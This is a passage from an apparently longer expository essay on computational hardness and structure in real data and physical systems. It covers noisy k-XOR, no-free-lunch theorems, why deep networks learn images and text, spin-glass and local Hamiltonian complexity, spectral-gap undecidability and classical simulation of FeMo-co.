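When each equation involves only k variables, the problem is called noisy k-XOR. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) points out that a common method of predicting hardness gives wrong predictions for this problem. The method is to study restricted families of algorithms, such as tests that compute a low-degree polynomial of the input. With fewer than about n^(k/2) equations, low-degree tests fail at every noise level the paper considers. Yet if the error rate is somewhat below 1/n, Gaussian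 elimination needs only slightly more than n equations. It finds a set of at most n + 1 equations whose left-hand sides cancel. Because errors are so rare, the right-hand sides probably cancel too, whereas random right-hand sides would cancel only half the time.

*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to the conjecture that noisy k-XOR is hard whenever the equations form a good expander, which means that any small collection of equations involves many different variables. It constructs expanding systems that an algorithm can tell from random noise in time polynomial in the number of equations, even when a third of the equations are wrong. The algorithm exploits the fact that the system is a Reed–Muller code, a classical error-correcting code with known decoding methods. Low-degree tests can't detect this structure. As in Lipton's story of the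 planar graphs, these systems looked hard only because nobody had recognised their structure.

### No-free-lunch theorems

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no general-purpose problem solver can exist. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version, which is for optimisation algorithms that search for a high value of an unknown function by evaluating it at one point at a time. All such algorithms that never repeat a point perform equally well on average over all functions from one finite set to another. If all functions are equally likely, the values at different points are independent, so the values seen so far give no information about the next one, whichever point the algorithm picks.

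The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a search method can beat blind guessing only if some functions are more likely than others. This supports the structure argument's emphasis on where instances come from. But almost all the functions the theorem averages over are incompressible tables that no realistic source would produce, so it doesn't show that search must fail in the real world. It also counts evaluations rather than computing time. And because it treats the function as a black box, it doesn't apply to a SAT solver, which can read the formula it is working on.

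The theorem also doesn't imply that structure is enough to make a problem easy. Consider functions on 20-bit strings that equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. Each can be described in little more than 20 bits, while a typical table of zeros and ones of the same size needs about a million. If every position of the 1 is equally likely, every search method still needs about 524,000 evaluations on average to find it. Simplicity doesn't help because each 0 rules out only the point just evaluated.

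### Compositional sparsity

Compositional sparsity is another proposal, besides low complexity, for what real problems have in common. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that deep neural networks succeed because the functions they learn are compositionally sparse. A compositionally sparse function is built from a polynomial number of smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few variables.

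They prove that every efficiently computable function has this property. Poggio (2025) explains the construction in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, changes its tape one cell at a time, and a cell's new content depends only on a few nearby symbols and the machine's internal state. Writing out every step of a polynomial-time computation therefore gives a polynomial-size network of small local operations.

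This guarantees that a compact representation exists. To approximate a suitable function of d variables to within an error ε, a deep network that copies the function's structure needs on the order of d/ε² parameters, while a network with one hidden layer may need (1/ε)ᵈ. With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,000 parameters compared with 10²⁰, ignoring constants.

Compositional sparsity doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a function's sparse representation from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which implies that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all functions with small circuits from inputs and outputs alone. Encryption functions are efficiently computable, so they are compositionally sparse, as image recognition is. Sparsity therefore can't explain why networks learn image recognition but not encryption.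 Poggio's paper also claims that sparsity leads to efficient optimisation, but it gives no proof that would get around the 1986 result.

The extra factor may be access to intermediate steps. Both papers argue that a model can learn any efficiently computable function if its training data include the outputs of the small functions that make up the larger one. Some functions already contain such steps. A staircase function adds parities of increasing size, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each variable is 1 or −1. A network can learn the first term and then extend it one variable at a time. The last term alone has no such starting point, which makes a parity over many variables much harder to learn.

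### Measuring structure for a limited observer

If the same data can look structured to one observer and random to another, a measure of structure has to account for the observer's resources. Finzi and colleagues propose one called epiplexity. They consider all probabilistic models that run within a time limit and select the one that minimises the length of the model plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using it. Epiplexity is the length of that model. The expected number of bits for the data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer. They prove that, for polynomial-time observers, the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

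They also measured epiplexity using cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step according to a rule that takes only eight bits to specify. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. The models quickly learned to do this under rule 15 but made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54 they kept improving as training continued, which indicates high epiplexity. The three rules have equally short descriptions, so description length couldn't have predicted these differences.

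In another test with rule 30, the models received all but h bits of the starting row, and the computation needed to reach the best possible prediction grew exponentially with h. Among natural data, text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games. Over 99% of the information in a set of small images counted as random for the models. These estimates are based on particular neural networks, and a better learning method might find more structure.

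Learnable structure may also be useless for a given task. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) trained image models with objectives derived from epiplexity. One version's internal representation was much easier to predict than another's, but it classified only 3.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 7.0% for the other. Both scores are very low and the experiments were small, but the results illustrate why a definition of exploitable structure should name the task.

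A definition of "structured" should also name the algorithms. For a given problem, class of algorithms and time limit, a source of instances has exploitable structure if some algorithm in the class solves a larger share of the source's instances within the limit than any algorithm in the class solves of random instances of the same size. The class must be fixed before anyone measures performance, or "structured" will again just mean "solved". It also can't include every possible program, or a program that just looks up stored answers would count. Premise 3 then becomes a separate empirical claim for each source and each class of algorithms. It also requires that the algorithms solve most of the source's instances, since doing slightly better than on random instances wouldn't make them easy.

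## How physical law shapes the data a learner meets

Neural networks classify photographs well, so photographs evidently have structure that the networks can exploit. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) tried to trace that structure to the laws of physics.

They were puzzled by how small the networks are. Suppose a network receives a greyscale picture of a million pixels, each with one of 256 brightness values, and must output the probability that it shows a cat. There are 256^1,000,000 possible pictures, a number with about 2.4 million digits, and an arbitrary function could assign a different probability to each. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters do this kind of task quite well.

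### Counting the parameters

Lin and colleagues start from the reverse question of how probable each arrangement of pixels x is, given that the picture shows a cat. They work with H(x) = −ln p(x), the negative logarithm of that probability. Physicists would call H an energy function, because the same formula relates energy to probability in a system at a fixed temperature, where states of lower energy are more likely. Once a network has computed H for cats and H for dogs, one more simple layer can turn the two energies into the probability that the picture shows each animal.

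A polynomial can approximate any smooth H. It is the sum of a constant, multiples of single pixel values, multiples of products of two pixel values, and so on. A learner has to get the coefficients right, and three properties common in physics reduce how many there are.

The first is low degree. Energy functions in physics rarely multiply more than four variables together, partly because higher-degree terms tend to be negligible when one observes only large-scale quantities. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. With n = 1,000,000 and d = 2, that is 1,000,002 × 1,000,001 / 2, or about 500 billion.

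Physical interactions are also local, since things directly affect only what is next to them. A picture of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels has about two million pairs of neighbouring pixels. If H contains only the products of those pairs, plus a linear and a squared term for each pixel, about four million coefficients remain.

Finally, the laws of physics are the same everywhere. If the same rules apply across the picture, all horizontal pairs share one coefficient, all vertical pairs share another, and the number of coefficients falls to five. Lin and colleagues do a similar count for a microphone recording and get three. The standard model of particle physics has 32 parameters.

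### From energy functions to deep networks

A network also has to compute H, which mostly means multiplying. A neuron applies a fixed curve σ to a weighted sum of its inputs. Near a point where the curve bends, σ(z) is approximately a + bz + cz² for small z, so four neurons are enough to multiply u by v. They receive u + v, −u − v, u − v and −u + v, and the network adds the first two outputs and subtracts the other two. The constants and linear terms cancel, leaving 2c(u + v)² − 2c(u − v)² = 8cuv, and dividing by 8c gives approximately uv.

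Shrinking the inputs and scaling up the output can make the error as small as one likes without adding neurons. The energy function with only neighbouring pairs contains about three million products, so at four neurons per product, roughly 12 million neurons can compute it.

Lin and colleagues argue that depth is useful because many of the physical processes that generate data are chains of simple steps. In one of their examples, a few cosmological parameters determine how the density of the early universe varied, which determines the pattern of the microwave background radiation. Our galaxy and the receiver then add noise, and a satellite records about 10¹² numbers.

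If each step depends only on the result of the previous one, a learner can work backwards one step at a time and lose only the information about the original parameters that the noise has already destroyed. A deep network can do this by devoting some of its layers to each step. A network that does everything at once can need far more neurons. A tree of 31 multiplication gates, with 124 neurons in total, can multiply 32 numbers. Lin and colleagues proved that a network with a single layer between input and output needs 2³² neurons for this, or about 4.3 billion.

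These results concern which functions a network of feasible size can express. Lin and colleagues set aside how fast a network can learn them, and as with compositional sparsity, a compact representation may exist that nobody can find from examples. The result about working backwards likewise concerns information, not computing time. Multiplying two large primes destroys no information about them, yet it is a candidate one-way function. Finding the lowest-energy configuration can also be hard, even when the energy function is compact and known.

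Lin and colleagues add that if someone observes only some of the variables in a simple system, or complicated functions of them, the resulting distribution is usually complicated. Photographs seem to be an example. A camera records light from the front surfaces of objects but not from what is behind them, so the pixels are not the variables that appear in physical laws.

### The statistics of photographs

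Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, agree that facts about the world help to explain why deep neural networks succeed, but doubt that the relevant facts concern low-degree energy functions. They argue that the functions that tell dogs from cats may be quite complicated, and that even if they were simple, someone would still have to explain how simplicity in physics bears on recognising images. They prefer to start from the measured statistics of the images.

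In the 1990s Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey state park. The pictures were scale-invariant, meaning their statistics stayed the same when the researchers averaged blocks of pixels, as if zooming out. Spatial frequency, k, is high for fine detail and low for large shapes, and the power of the contrast fell with it as 1/k^1.81. When Ruderman reduced every pixel to pure black or white, the exponent changed only slightly, to 1.80.

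Extreme contrasts were also more common than in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. An energy function of degree 2 always produces a Gaussian distribution, so the five-parameter model above can't describe real photographs.

Ruderman proposed a different model, in which an image is made by dropping cut-outs, each a single shade of grey, at random onto a flat surface so that later ones partly cover earlier ones. The resulting image has smooth regions separated by sharp edges, and it is scale-invariant if the apparent sizes of the cut-outs follow a power law. In a photograph, apparent size depends on how big an object is and how far away. So the structure does come from the physical world, through opaque objects of many sizes at many distances, but the degree of the fundamental equations does not directly explain it.

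Correlations between pairs of pixels help show where one object ends and another begins. Batterman and Woodward argue that identifying the object takes correlations among three or more pixels. Working with Stephan Wojtowytsch, they measured how often two or three pixels at given distances from each other were all white in a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits such as fours and sevens differed more clearly in the plots for three pixels than in the plots for two. This is suggestive, but they compared the plots by eye and didn't report how accurately the correlations classify digits. They also cite experiments by Maria Refinetti and colleagues, which indicate that networks first learn averages and pairwise correlations and only later use higher-order ones.

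If these statistics matter, networks should do worse on data that lack them, and Batterman and Woodward give two examples. One is that networks can memorise training data with random labels but then fail on new data. This is weak evidence for their account, because randomising the labels of photographs destroys only the connection between picture and label and leaves the pictures as smooth and scale-invariant as before.

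Tables of data are a better test, since neighbouring entries in a table need not be similar. In comparisons published in 2022, neural networks did worse on typical tables than methods based on decision trees. But the success of the tree-based methods means that the tables also had exploitable structure, of a kind that suited those methods better than neural networks.

Locality describes images better than low degree does. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, clean up each pixel using mainly a limited area around it. Earlier work had attributed this to the design of the networks. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the best linear method for removing noise behaves similarly, because of correlations between pixels in the training images. The patterns were drastically different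 on specialised data sets, so locality in physics doesn't guarantee the same kind of locality in every collection of images.

### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of variables needed to describe how its items vary. If a camera photographs a turning statue under constant light, the only variable is the angle, no matter how many pixels each picture has. Researchers can estimate the dimension from the distances between similar items, because in d dimensions the number of items within distance r of a given one grows like rᵈ.

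In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this method to estimate a dimension of 7 to 13 for handwritten digits and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although each ImageNet picture consisted of 150,528 numbers. They also generated sets of dog pictures and controlled the intrinsic dimension of each set. Networks needed more examples to tell two breeds apart when the intrinsic dimension was higher, but increasing the number of pixels made little difference.

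Low dimension can't be the full explanation. These dimensions are low compared with the number of pixels, but still high for a learner whose need for examples grows exponentially with dimension. A cube in 26 dimensions has 2²⁶ (about 67 million) corners, so even one example per corner would take more pictures than the roughly 14 million in ImageNet.

More recent measurements make the problem worse. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate −ln p, which Lin and colleagues call the energy, for ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 grey pixels. They estimate that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible pictures are natural images. That is a minute fraction, but identifying one natural image among the rest still takes about 4.2 bits per pixel, out of a possible 8.

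Guth and colleagues also found that the dimension varies across the collection. It was low near a picture of a small object on a blank background and close to the maximum of 4,096 near a picture full of dense texture. It also depended on the size of the neighbourhood they examined. This may be part of the reason Pope and colleagues got much lower numbers, since they averaged over pictures that were probably quite far apart.

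Networks learn these images anyway. When Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images, both assigned nearly the same probability to each image. The researchers concluded that the dimensions they measured are too high to explain this, and that natural images must have other regularities that nobody has described yet. For photographs, the case for premise 3 therefore rests more on the observed success of networks in learning them than on a derivation from physics.

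### Text and human behaviour

Lin and colleagues expected text, drawings and music to be more complex than simple physical systems, but still much closer to natural data than to random functions. They didn't test this. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether measured properties of text predict how quickly a language model improves with more data. Such a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how poor the predictions are.

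In measurements of text, the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token given the n preceding tokens falls roughly as n^(−γ). In a training text of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect a real correlation only up to the distance where n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), which is about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. Substituting this distance for n in n^(−γ) shows that the part of the loss that more data can remove should shrink as P^(−γ/(2β)).

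For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Models they trained from scratch improved at rates consistent with both predictions. At those rates, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 42 times as much text for the stories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

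The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within reach. Experiments supported this assumption for the networks tested, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks, so the result again depends on the class of algorithms. They also had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, so the prediction isn't fully independent of what it predicts. The models in these experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context, equivalent to a few sentences.

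Steady improvement with more data isn't by itself evidence that text has special structure. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained networks to predict random walks, in which each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour on a random graph of about 8,000 points. These data contained no power laws, yet the loss fell as a power law with more data or larger networks.

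Barkeshli and colleagues also trained networks on web text and on increasingly simplified imitations of it, down to one in which each token depended only on the token before. The exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5 throughout. That is far from the values Cagnetta and colleagues found, but the two groups used different texts and fitted their curves differently. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that ignoring the part of the loss that can't be removed may more than halve an exponent, so it is too early to treat any of these exponents as a general property of language.

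The simplifications from physics carry over to text only in part. In text, correlations fall with distance as a power law, which is slower than the exponential fall that would occur if each word depended only on the previous one. An energy function that links only neighbouring words therefore can't be right, so text can't use the assumption that reduced the number of coefficients for images from 500 billion to four million. Hierarchy carries over better, because words form phrases and phrases form sentences, and this nested structure can produce the slow decline in correlations.

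Physical law gives little reason to expect human behaviour in general to be predictable. People obey physical laws, but so does a computer running a pseudorandom generator, and its output is hard to predict. Text may also be easier to predict than most behaviour, since people usually write to be understood. Researchers therefore have to measure directly how well a learner can predict other behaviour.

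## Local physical rules that encode hard problems

Locality shortens the description of a physical system, which is why the energy function for a picture needed so few coefficients. Questions about the system can still be hard. The best-studied question is how to find the ground state, the configuration with the lowest energy. Finding this state can be NP-hard even when each particle interacts only with its neighbours.

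### Spin glasses

In the standard model of a spin glass, a magnet with disordered interactions, each atom i has a spin sᵢ that is either +1 or −1, and the energy is

E = Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ

The first sum runs over all pairs of interacting spins. A pair has lower energy when its spins differ if the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive, and when they agree if it is negative. The numbers hᵢ represent a magnetic field that pushes individual spins one way or the other.

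In a triangle of three spins with every coupling equal to 1 and no field, each pair has lower energy when its spins differ. But a spin has only two values, so at least two of the three must agree. In two of the eight configurations all three agree, and the energy is 3. In the other six, one pair agrees and two pairs differ, so the energy is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. No configuration reaches −3, which would require all three pairs to differ, and physicists call such a loop frustrated. Changing one coupling to −1 removes the frustration, because the two spins it joins can now agree while the third differs from both. A large lattice has many overlapping frustrated loops, and a choice that lowers the energy of one loop may raise the energy of the next.

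Barahona (1982) proved in *On the computational complexity of Ising spin glass models* that an algorithm can find the ground state of an Ising spin glass in polynomial time if the lattice is flat and two-dimensional and there is no magnetic field. The paper also proved that the problem is NP-hard with a field or in three dimensions.

The flat case is easy because it reduces to a pairing problem. A coupling is violated if its two spins take values that raise its energy. Every frustrated cell of the lattice has an odd number of violated couplings around it, and every other cell has an even number. The violated couplings therefore form chains that link frustrated cells in pairs, and fast algorithms can find the pairing with the lowest total energy. A magnetic field has the same effect as one extra spin, fixed at +1 and coupled to all the others. On all but the smallest lattices, adding these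 links makes crossings unavoidable, so the method fails.

A second layer of atoms also introduces crossings. The review *Spin-glass dynamics* (2024) notes that one of Barahona's NP-hard cases is a lattice only two layers thick. Moore comments that an extra layer presumably doesn't change the material's bulk properties, so it is unclear how closely NP-hardness relates to physical behaviour.

Typical instances can be much easier than Barahona's worst cases. *From local to global ground states in Ising spin glasses* (Zintchenko, Hastings and Troyer, 2014) reports simulations of two-dimensional lattices with random couplings and random fields of typical strength h. The energy needed to flip a cluster of spins of width ℓ against its surroundings fell roughly as ℓ^(−0.33), and the cluster contained about ℓ^1.84 spins. The random fields on these spins mostly cancel, leaving a net effect of about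 h·ℓ^0.92. Once ℓ exceeds roughly h^(−0.8), this effect outweighs the influence of the surroundings, and the spin at the centre of a patch of width ℓ takes the same value whatever happens outside the patch.

An algorithm can then solve the lattice patch by patch. A field ten times weaker requires patches about six times as wide, and the time to solve a patch grows exponentially with its width. For any fixed field, though, Zintchenko and colleagues estimate that the total time is polynomial in the number of spins. The estimate relies on exponents fitted to simulations, so it isn't a proof. The median running time of their exact solver also seemed to grow polynomially, even without a field.

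The couplings in these experiments were random, so the solver wasn't exploiting any pattern in them. The instances were easy because distant spins hardly affected each other. This supports the structure argument's appeal to physical law, but only where influence fades with distance. In the spin glasses for which Gamarnik and colleagues describe an overlap gap, all the spins interact directly, so no patch is independent of the rest.

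### Quantum particles on a line

The classical problem is easy in one dimension. Suppose each particle on a line has r possible states and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. An algorithm can move along the line and record, for each state of the current particle, the lowest possible energy of the particles up to that point. Each step compares r² combinations, so 1,000 particles with 12 states each take about 144,000 comparisons.

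Quantum particles can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of classical configurations. Describing a superposition may take rⁿ numbers. The energy function becomes a matrix called the Hamiltonian, which is local if it is a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles. The local Hamiltonian problem is to decide whether the lowest energy is at most E or at least E + Δ, given that one of the two is true and that Δ shrinks no faster than polynomially as n grows.

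The local Hamiltonian problem is complete for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. In QMA, the proposed solution is a quantum state, and a quantum computer must be able to check it in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Here the solution is a low-energy state, and the computer checks it by measuring its energy. Theorists believe that even quantum computers can't solve QMA-complete problems efficiently. According to *Complexity classification of local Hamiltonian problems*, the problem can be QMA-complete even when each term in the Hamiltonian involves only two particles.

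The local Hamiltonian problem is QMA-complete even for particles on a line, which many researchers had expected to be an exception. Aharonov, Gottesman and colleagues (2007) proved this in *The power of quantum systems on a line* for particles with 12 states each, and *The Local Hamiltonian problem on a line with eight states is QMA-complete* (2013) lowered the number to eight.

The proof writes a computation into the interactions, using an idea of Richard Feynman's. If |ψₜ⟩ is the state of a quantum computer after t steps, the ground state is meant to be a superposition of the whole history, with a clock reading attached to each step:

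(|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|ψ₁⟩ + … + |T−1⟩|ψ_(T−1)⟩) / √T

Some terms of the Hamiltonian add energy if consecutive steps don't match the program, and others add energy if the computation starts incorrectly or ends by rejecting. Each step of a computation changes only a few particles, so local terms are enough. If the program checks proposed solutions, a state of sufficiently low energy exists exactly when some solution passes the check.

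Aharonov and colleagues explain that time here acts as an extra dimension, so a line of quantum particles resembles a two-dimensional classical grid, for which the corresponding problem is NP-complete. Their main obstacle was that some invalid configurations cannot be detected by checking each pair of neighbouring particles. They chose the rules so that any such configuration would evolve into one that these checks can detect, which also raises its energy.

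In that construction, the interactions vary along the line, so the designer can encode the program in them. Gottesman and Irani's *The Quantum and Classical Complexity of Translationally Invariant Tiling and Hamiltonian Problems* (2009) shows that chains can still be hard when the interactions between all neighbours are identical, just as the laws of physics are the same everywhere. Only the length of the chain varies between instances, so it serves as the input.

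### A question that no algorithm can answer

The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its lowest energy and the next lowest. A material is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive value as the system grows, and gapless if the possible energies form a continuum directly above the lowest one. Much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures depends on whether it is gapped or gapless.

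Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a square lattice of particles is gapped or gapless, even when all neighbouring particles interact according to the same rules. For every whole number n, they constructed such a lattice that is gapped if a certain universal Turing machine halts on input n and gapless if it runs forever. An algorithm that could always tell which is the case would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

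Here too the interactions encode a computation. One entry in the interaction matrices is a complex number whose angle encodes n in binary. The ground state contains the history of a quantum program that reads these digits and then runs the Turing machine on them. A second layer of the lattice forms a tiling pattern that never repeats exactly. The pattern contains squares whose sizes are the powers of 4, each with room for one copy of the machine. If the machine halts, every large enough square adds a little energy. The number of these squares grows with the area of the lattice, so the energy they add grows without limit.

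Cubitt and colleagues turned this energy into a gap by combining the system with a gapless one, which has a continuum of energies, and giving each particle one extra state so that the lattice could also settle into a simple configuration with zero energy. If the machine halts, the growing energy lifts the continuum far above this configuration, leaving a gap of at least 1. If it doesn't halt, the continuum stays at the bottom of the energy range, leaving no gap.

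A computer can in principle calculate the gap of any finite lattice, so the theorem applies only to the infinite limit. But it undermines the usual practice of simulating larger and larger lattices and extrapolating, because a lattice may look gapless at every size anyone can simulate and then develop a gap at a size that no algorithm can predict.

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result to chains. Both proofs assumed particular conditions at the edges of the system. Xu, Schötz and colleagues removed this dependence in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026). They defined the gap by the energy cost of local disturbances deep inside an infinite system, and proved that it is still undecidable whether the gap is zero. They also gave an algorithm that computes guaranteed upper bounds on the gap. These bounds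 eventually come as close to the true gap as desired, but nobody can calculate in advance how long that will take.

Large simulations in 2011 indicated that the kagome antiferromagnet, a model magnet on a lattice of corner-sharing triangles, was gapped, but later ones found signs that it was gapless. The algorithm established that the gap is at most 0.94 times the interaction strength, which does not settle whether there is a gap.

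### How far the proofs reach

According to Moore, essentially the only known way to prove such a system hard is to build a computer inside it. The proofs therefore apply to families of systems in which someone can choose the interactions to suit a program. Aharonov and colleagues couldn't name a specific Hamiltonian that is hard. Cubitt and colleagues call their own models "highly artificial". Their estimates of how many states each particle needs involve large exponentials, while the spins in many real magnets have two states. They also don't know whether small changes to the interactions would destroy the effect.

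These limitations weaken the theorems as evidence about real materials, but they don't show that real materials are easy. A system could be hard even if no computer that anyone knows how to build would fit in it.

Occasionally the hard question comes from physics itself. String theory seems to allow a vast number of vacua, each with its own laws and energy density of empty space. In *Computational complexity of the landscape I*, Denef and Douglas proved that finding a vacuum that matches the observed energy density, about 10⁻¹²⁰ in natural units, is NP-complete in a simplified model. Even this is a worst-case result over all parameters of the model, whereas physicists would need to solve the problem only for the parameters that string theory gives.

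### Limited entanglement in gapped chains

Some local quantum systems are provably easy to solve. In *A polynomial-time algorithm for the ground state of 1D gapped local Hamiltonians* (2013), Landau, Vazirani and Vidick wanted to explain the success of the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method physicists had used on quantum chains for almost twenty years without a guarantee that it would work.

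In a gapped chain, the entanglement (quantum correlation) between the left and right sides of any cut stays below a fixed limit, however long the chain is. A matrix product state takes advantage of this by assigning a small table of numbers to each particle. The bond dimension, D, determines how much entanglement the tables can represent. For 100 particles with two states each, describing a general quantum state takes 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) numbers. A matrix product state with D = 50 takes at most 100 × 2 × 50² = 500,000.

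A short description of the ground state could still be hard to find. The algorithm of Landau and colleagues builds it from left to right, keeping a small collection of candidate states for the left part of the chain. At each stage it adds one particle, discards unneeded candidates, simplifies the rest, and applies an operation that brings them closer to the true ground state. Without the discarding and simplifying, the collection would grow exponentially.

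The 2014 paper *A polynomial-time algorithm for the ground state of one-dimensional gapped Hamiltonians* reports that the first version of this algorithm was efficient only for chains with almost no frustration, and gives a version that is efficient for all gapped chains. This is consistent with the hardness results because the gap in the hard chains shrinks as they get longer.

The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the chain's length, but the exponent can grow exponentially as the gap shrinks. The theorem also assumes that the chain has a gap, which no algorithm can determine in general. In higher dimensions, low entanglement isn't enough to make ground states easy to find. Classical spin glasses have ground states with no entanglement, yet finding them is NP-hard in Barahona's cases.

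### Ground states of real molecules

Chemists need ground-state energies to predict reactions. Molecules obey local physical laws, and nobody designed them to be difficult. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the common belief that quantum computers will compute these energies exponentially faster than classical ones. This belief can be true of chemistry in general only if classical methods need exponential time on typical molecules and quantum computers don't.

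They first examined clusters of iron and sulfur with two, four and eight metal atoms. A quantum computer finds the ground state by starting from an approximation to it, and it needs more attempts the less the two states overlap. For the best simple starting states, the overlap fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms. It was about 10⁻⁷ for the iron–molybdenum cofactor (FeMo-co), the part of the enzyme nitrogenase that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The computer would therefore need about ten million attempts. Better starting states exist, but a classical method that could find them might also find the energy directly.

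Lee and colleagues then measured how classical methods scale. Computing time grew almost linearly with size for chain-like hydrocarbons with up to 120 carbon atoms and for a three-dimensional model magnet with up to 1,000 sites. The relative error for the magnet stayed roughly constant. They found no evidence of exponential growth in these cases. But they chose some of the cases because exact answers were available for comparison, and they acknowledge that particular molecules may be exceptions.

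FeMo-co was a natural candidate for an exception because its unpaired electrons can be arranged in very many ways. One earlier calculation on the standard model of FeMo-co had an estimated error of 63 kcal/mol, while chemists want an error of about 1 kcal/mol. In January 2026, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues) reported a classical estimate of the ground-state energy with an uncertainty of about 1.25 kcal/mol.

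Zhai and colleagues succeeded because they recognised a structure that earlier calculations hadn't exploited. The model has 78,750 basic arrangements of spins and charges, but each important low-energy state is fairly simple once one starts from the right arrangement. The hard part is finding which arrangement gives the lowest energy. The team ranked the arrangements with fast calculations, discarded most of them, and used increasingly accurate methods on the rest. Two different methods then gave energies within 0.7 kcal/mol of each other.

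Both estimates depend on extrapolation, and Zhai and colleagues say there is no formal theory for it. Their best strict upper bound is 8.76 kcal/mol above the estimate from the same method. Bringing that bound within 1 kcal/mol would take about four billion processor-core hours, or 23 hours on the Frontier supercomputer if used ideally. A published estimate for a future quantum computer is 8.6 hours.

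In *Hunting for quantum advantage in electronic structure calculations*, Legeza, Menczer and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation for a cluster of four iron and four sulfur atoms that IBM and the Japanese institute RIKEN had listed as a test for quantum computers. Their largest run took 12.6 hours on a single computing node. Two ways of extrapolating the energy agreed to within 0.2 thousandths of a hartree, the usual unit of energy in such calculations. But another recent study had extrapolated to a value 1.8 thousandths higher, a difference slightly larger than the error of 1.6 thousandths that chemists regard as acceptable. The difference between extrapolations from the same data may therefore understate the error.

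A result for a single molecule doesn't show how the amount of computation needed grows with size. That may not matter for iron–sulfur clusters, since Lee and colleagues point out that FeMo-co and a related eight-iron cluster are the largest in nature. This part of chemistry may be manageable partly because the natural instances are small, and their small size is not evidence for premise 3.

### Recognising phases of matter

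Another basic task in physics is to identify the phase of a material, for example whether it is magnetically ordered. *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* (Schuster, Kufel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can be hard even for a quantum computer with many copies of the material's quantum state. The time needed can grow exponentially with the correlation range, the distance over which parts of the system are noticeably correlated. The result covers many kinds of quantum phase, and the paper proves similar hardness for classical phases.

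Physicists say two states are in the same phase if a short sequence of local operations that respects the system's symmetries can turn one into the other. Schuster and colleagues start with a simple representative of each phase and apply such a sequence, chosen so that the result looks random to any efficient observer. This sequence is the quantum equivalent of a pseudorandom generator. It doesn't change the phase, but it makes states from different phases look equally random, so no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. The proof assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve learning with errors, a problem related to learning parity with noise.

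A quantum computer could prepare these states, but they are doubtful models of natural materials. In the Hamiltonians that have them as ground states, the number of particles in each interaction grows with the correlation range, while the basic interactions in nature involve only a few particles. Schuster and colleagues leave open whether phases can be hard to recognise when every interaction involves a fixed number of particles. They also note that people easily recognise liquids, solids and magnets, and that nobody yet knows which physical property guarantees this.

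## Whether physical systems solve NP-hard problems

Finding the lowest-energy configuration of a spin glass can be NP-hard. Physicists often say that systems minimise their energy, but this does not imply that a spin glass reaches that configuration whenever it cools. If every spin glass did so, an agent could solve hard problems by building a system with the right interactions and waiting.

Physical systems do not always reach their lowest-energy state. A system loses energy through small changes, so it can stop at a local minimum, a configuration whose energy no small change can lower. Heat can push it over an energy barrier to a lower-energy configuration, but the average wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. At 10¹² attempts per second, crossing a barrier 30 times the typical thermal energy takes about ten seconds, and crossing one twice as high takes over three million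 years. Glass is a familiar result. The time it needs to reach equilibrium diverges as it approaches the glass transition, according to *A fidelity metric for quantum annealing* (2026).

### Soap films

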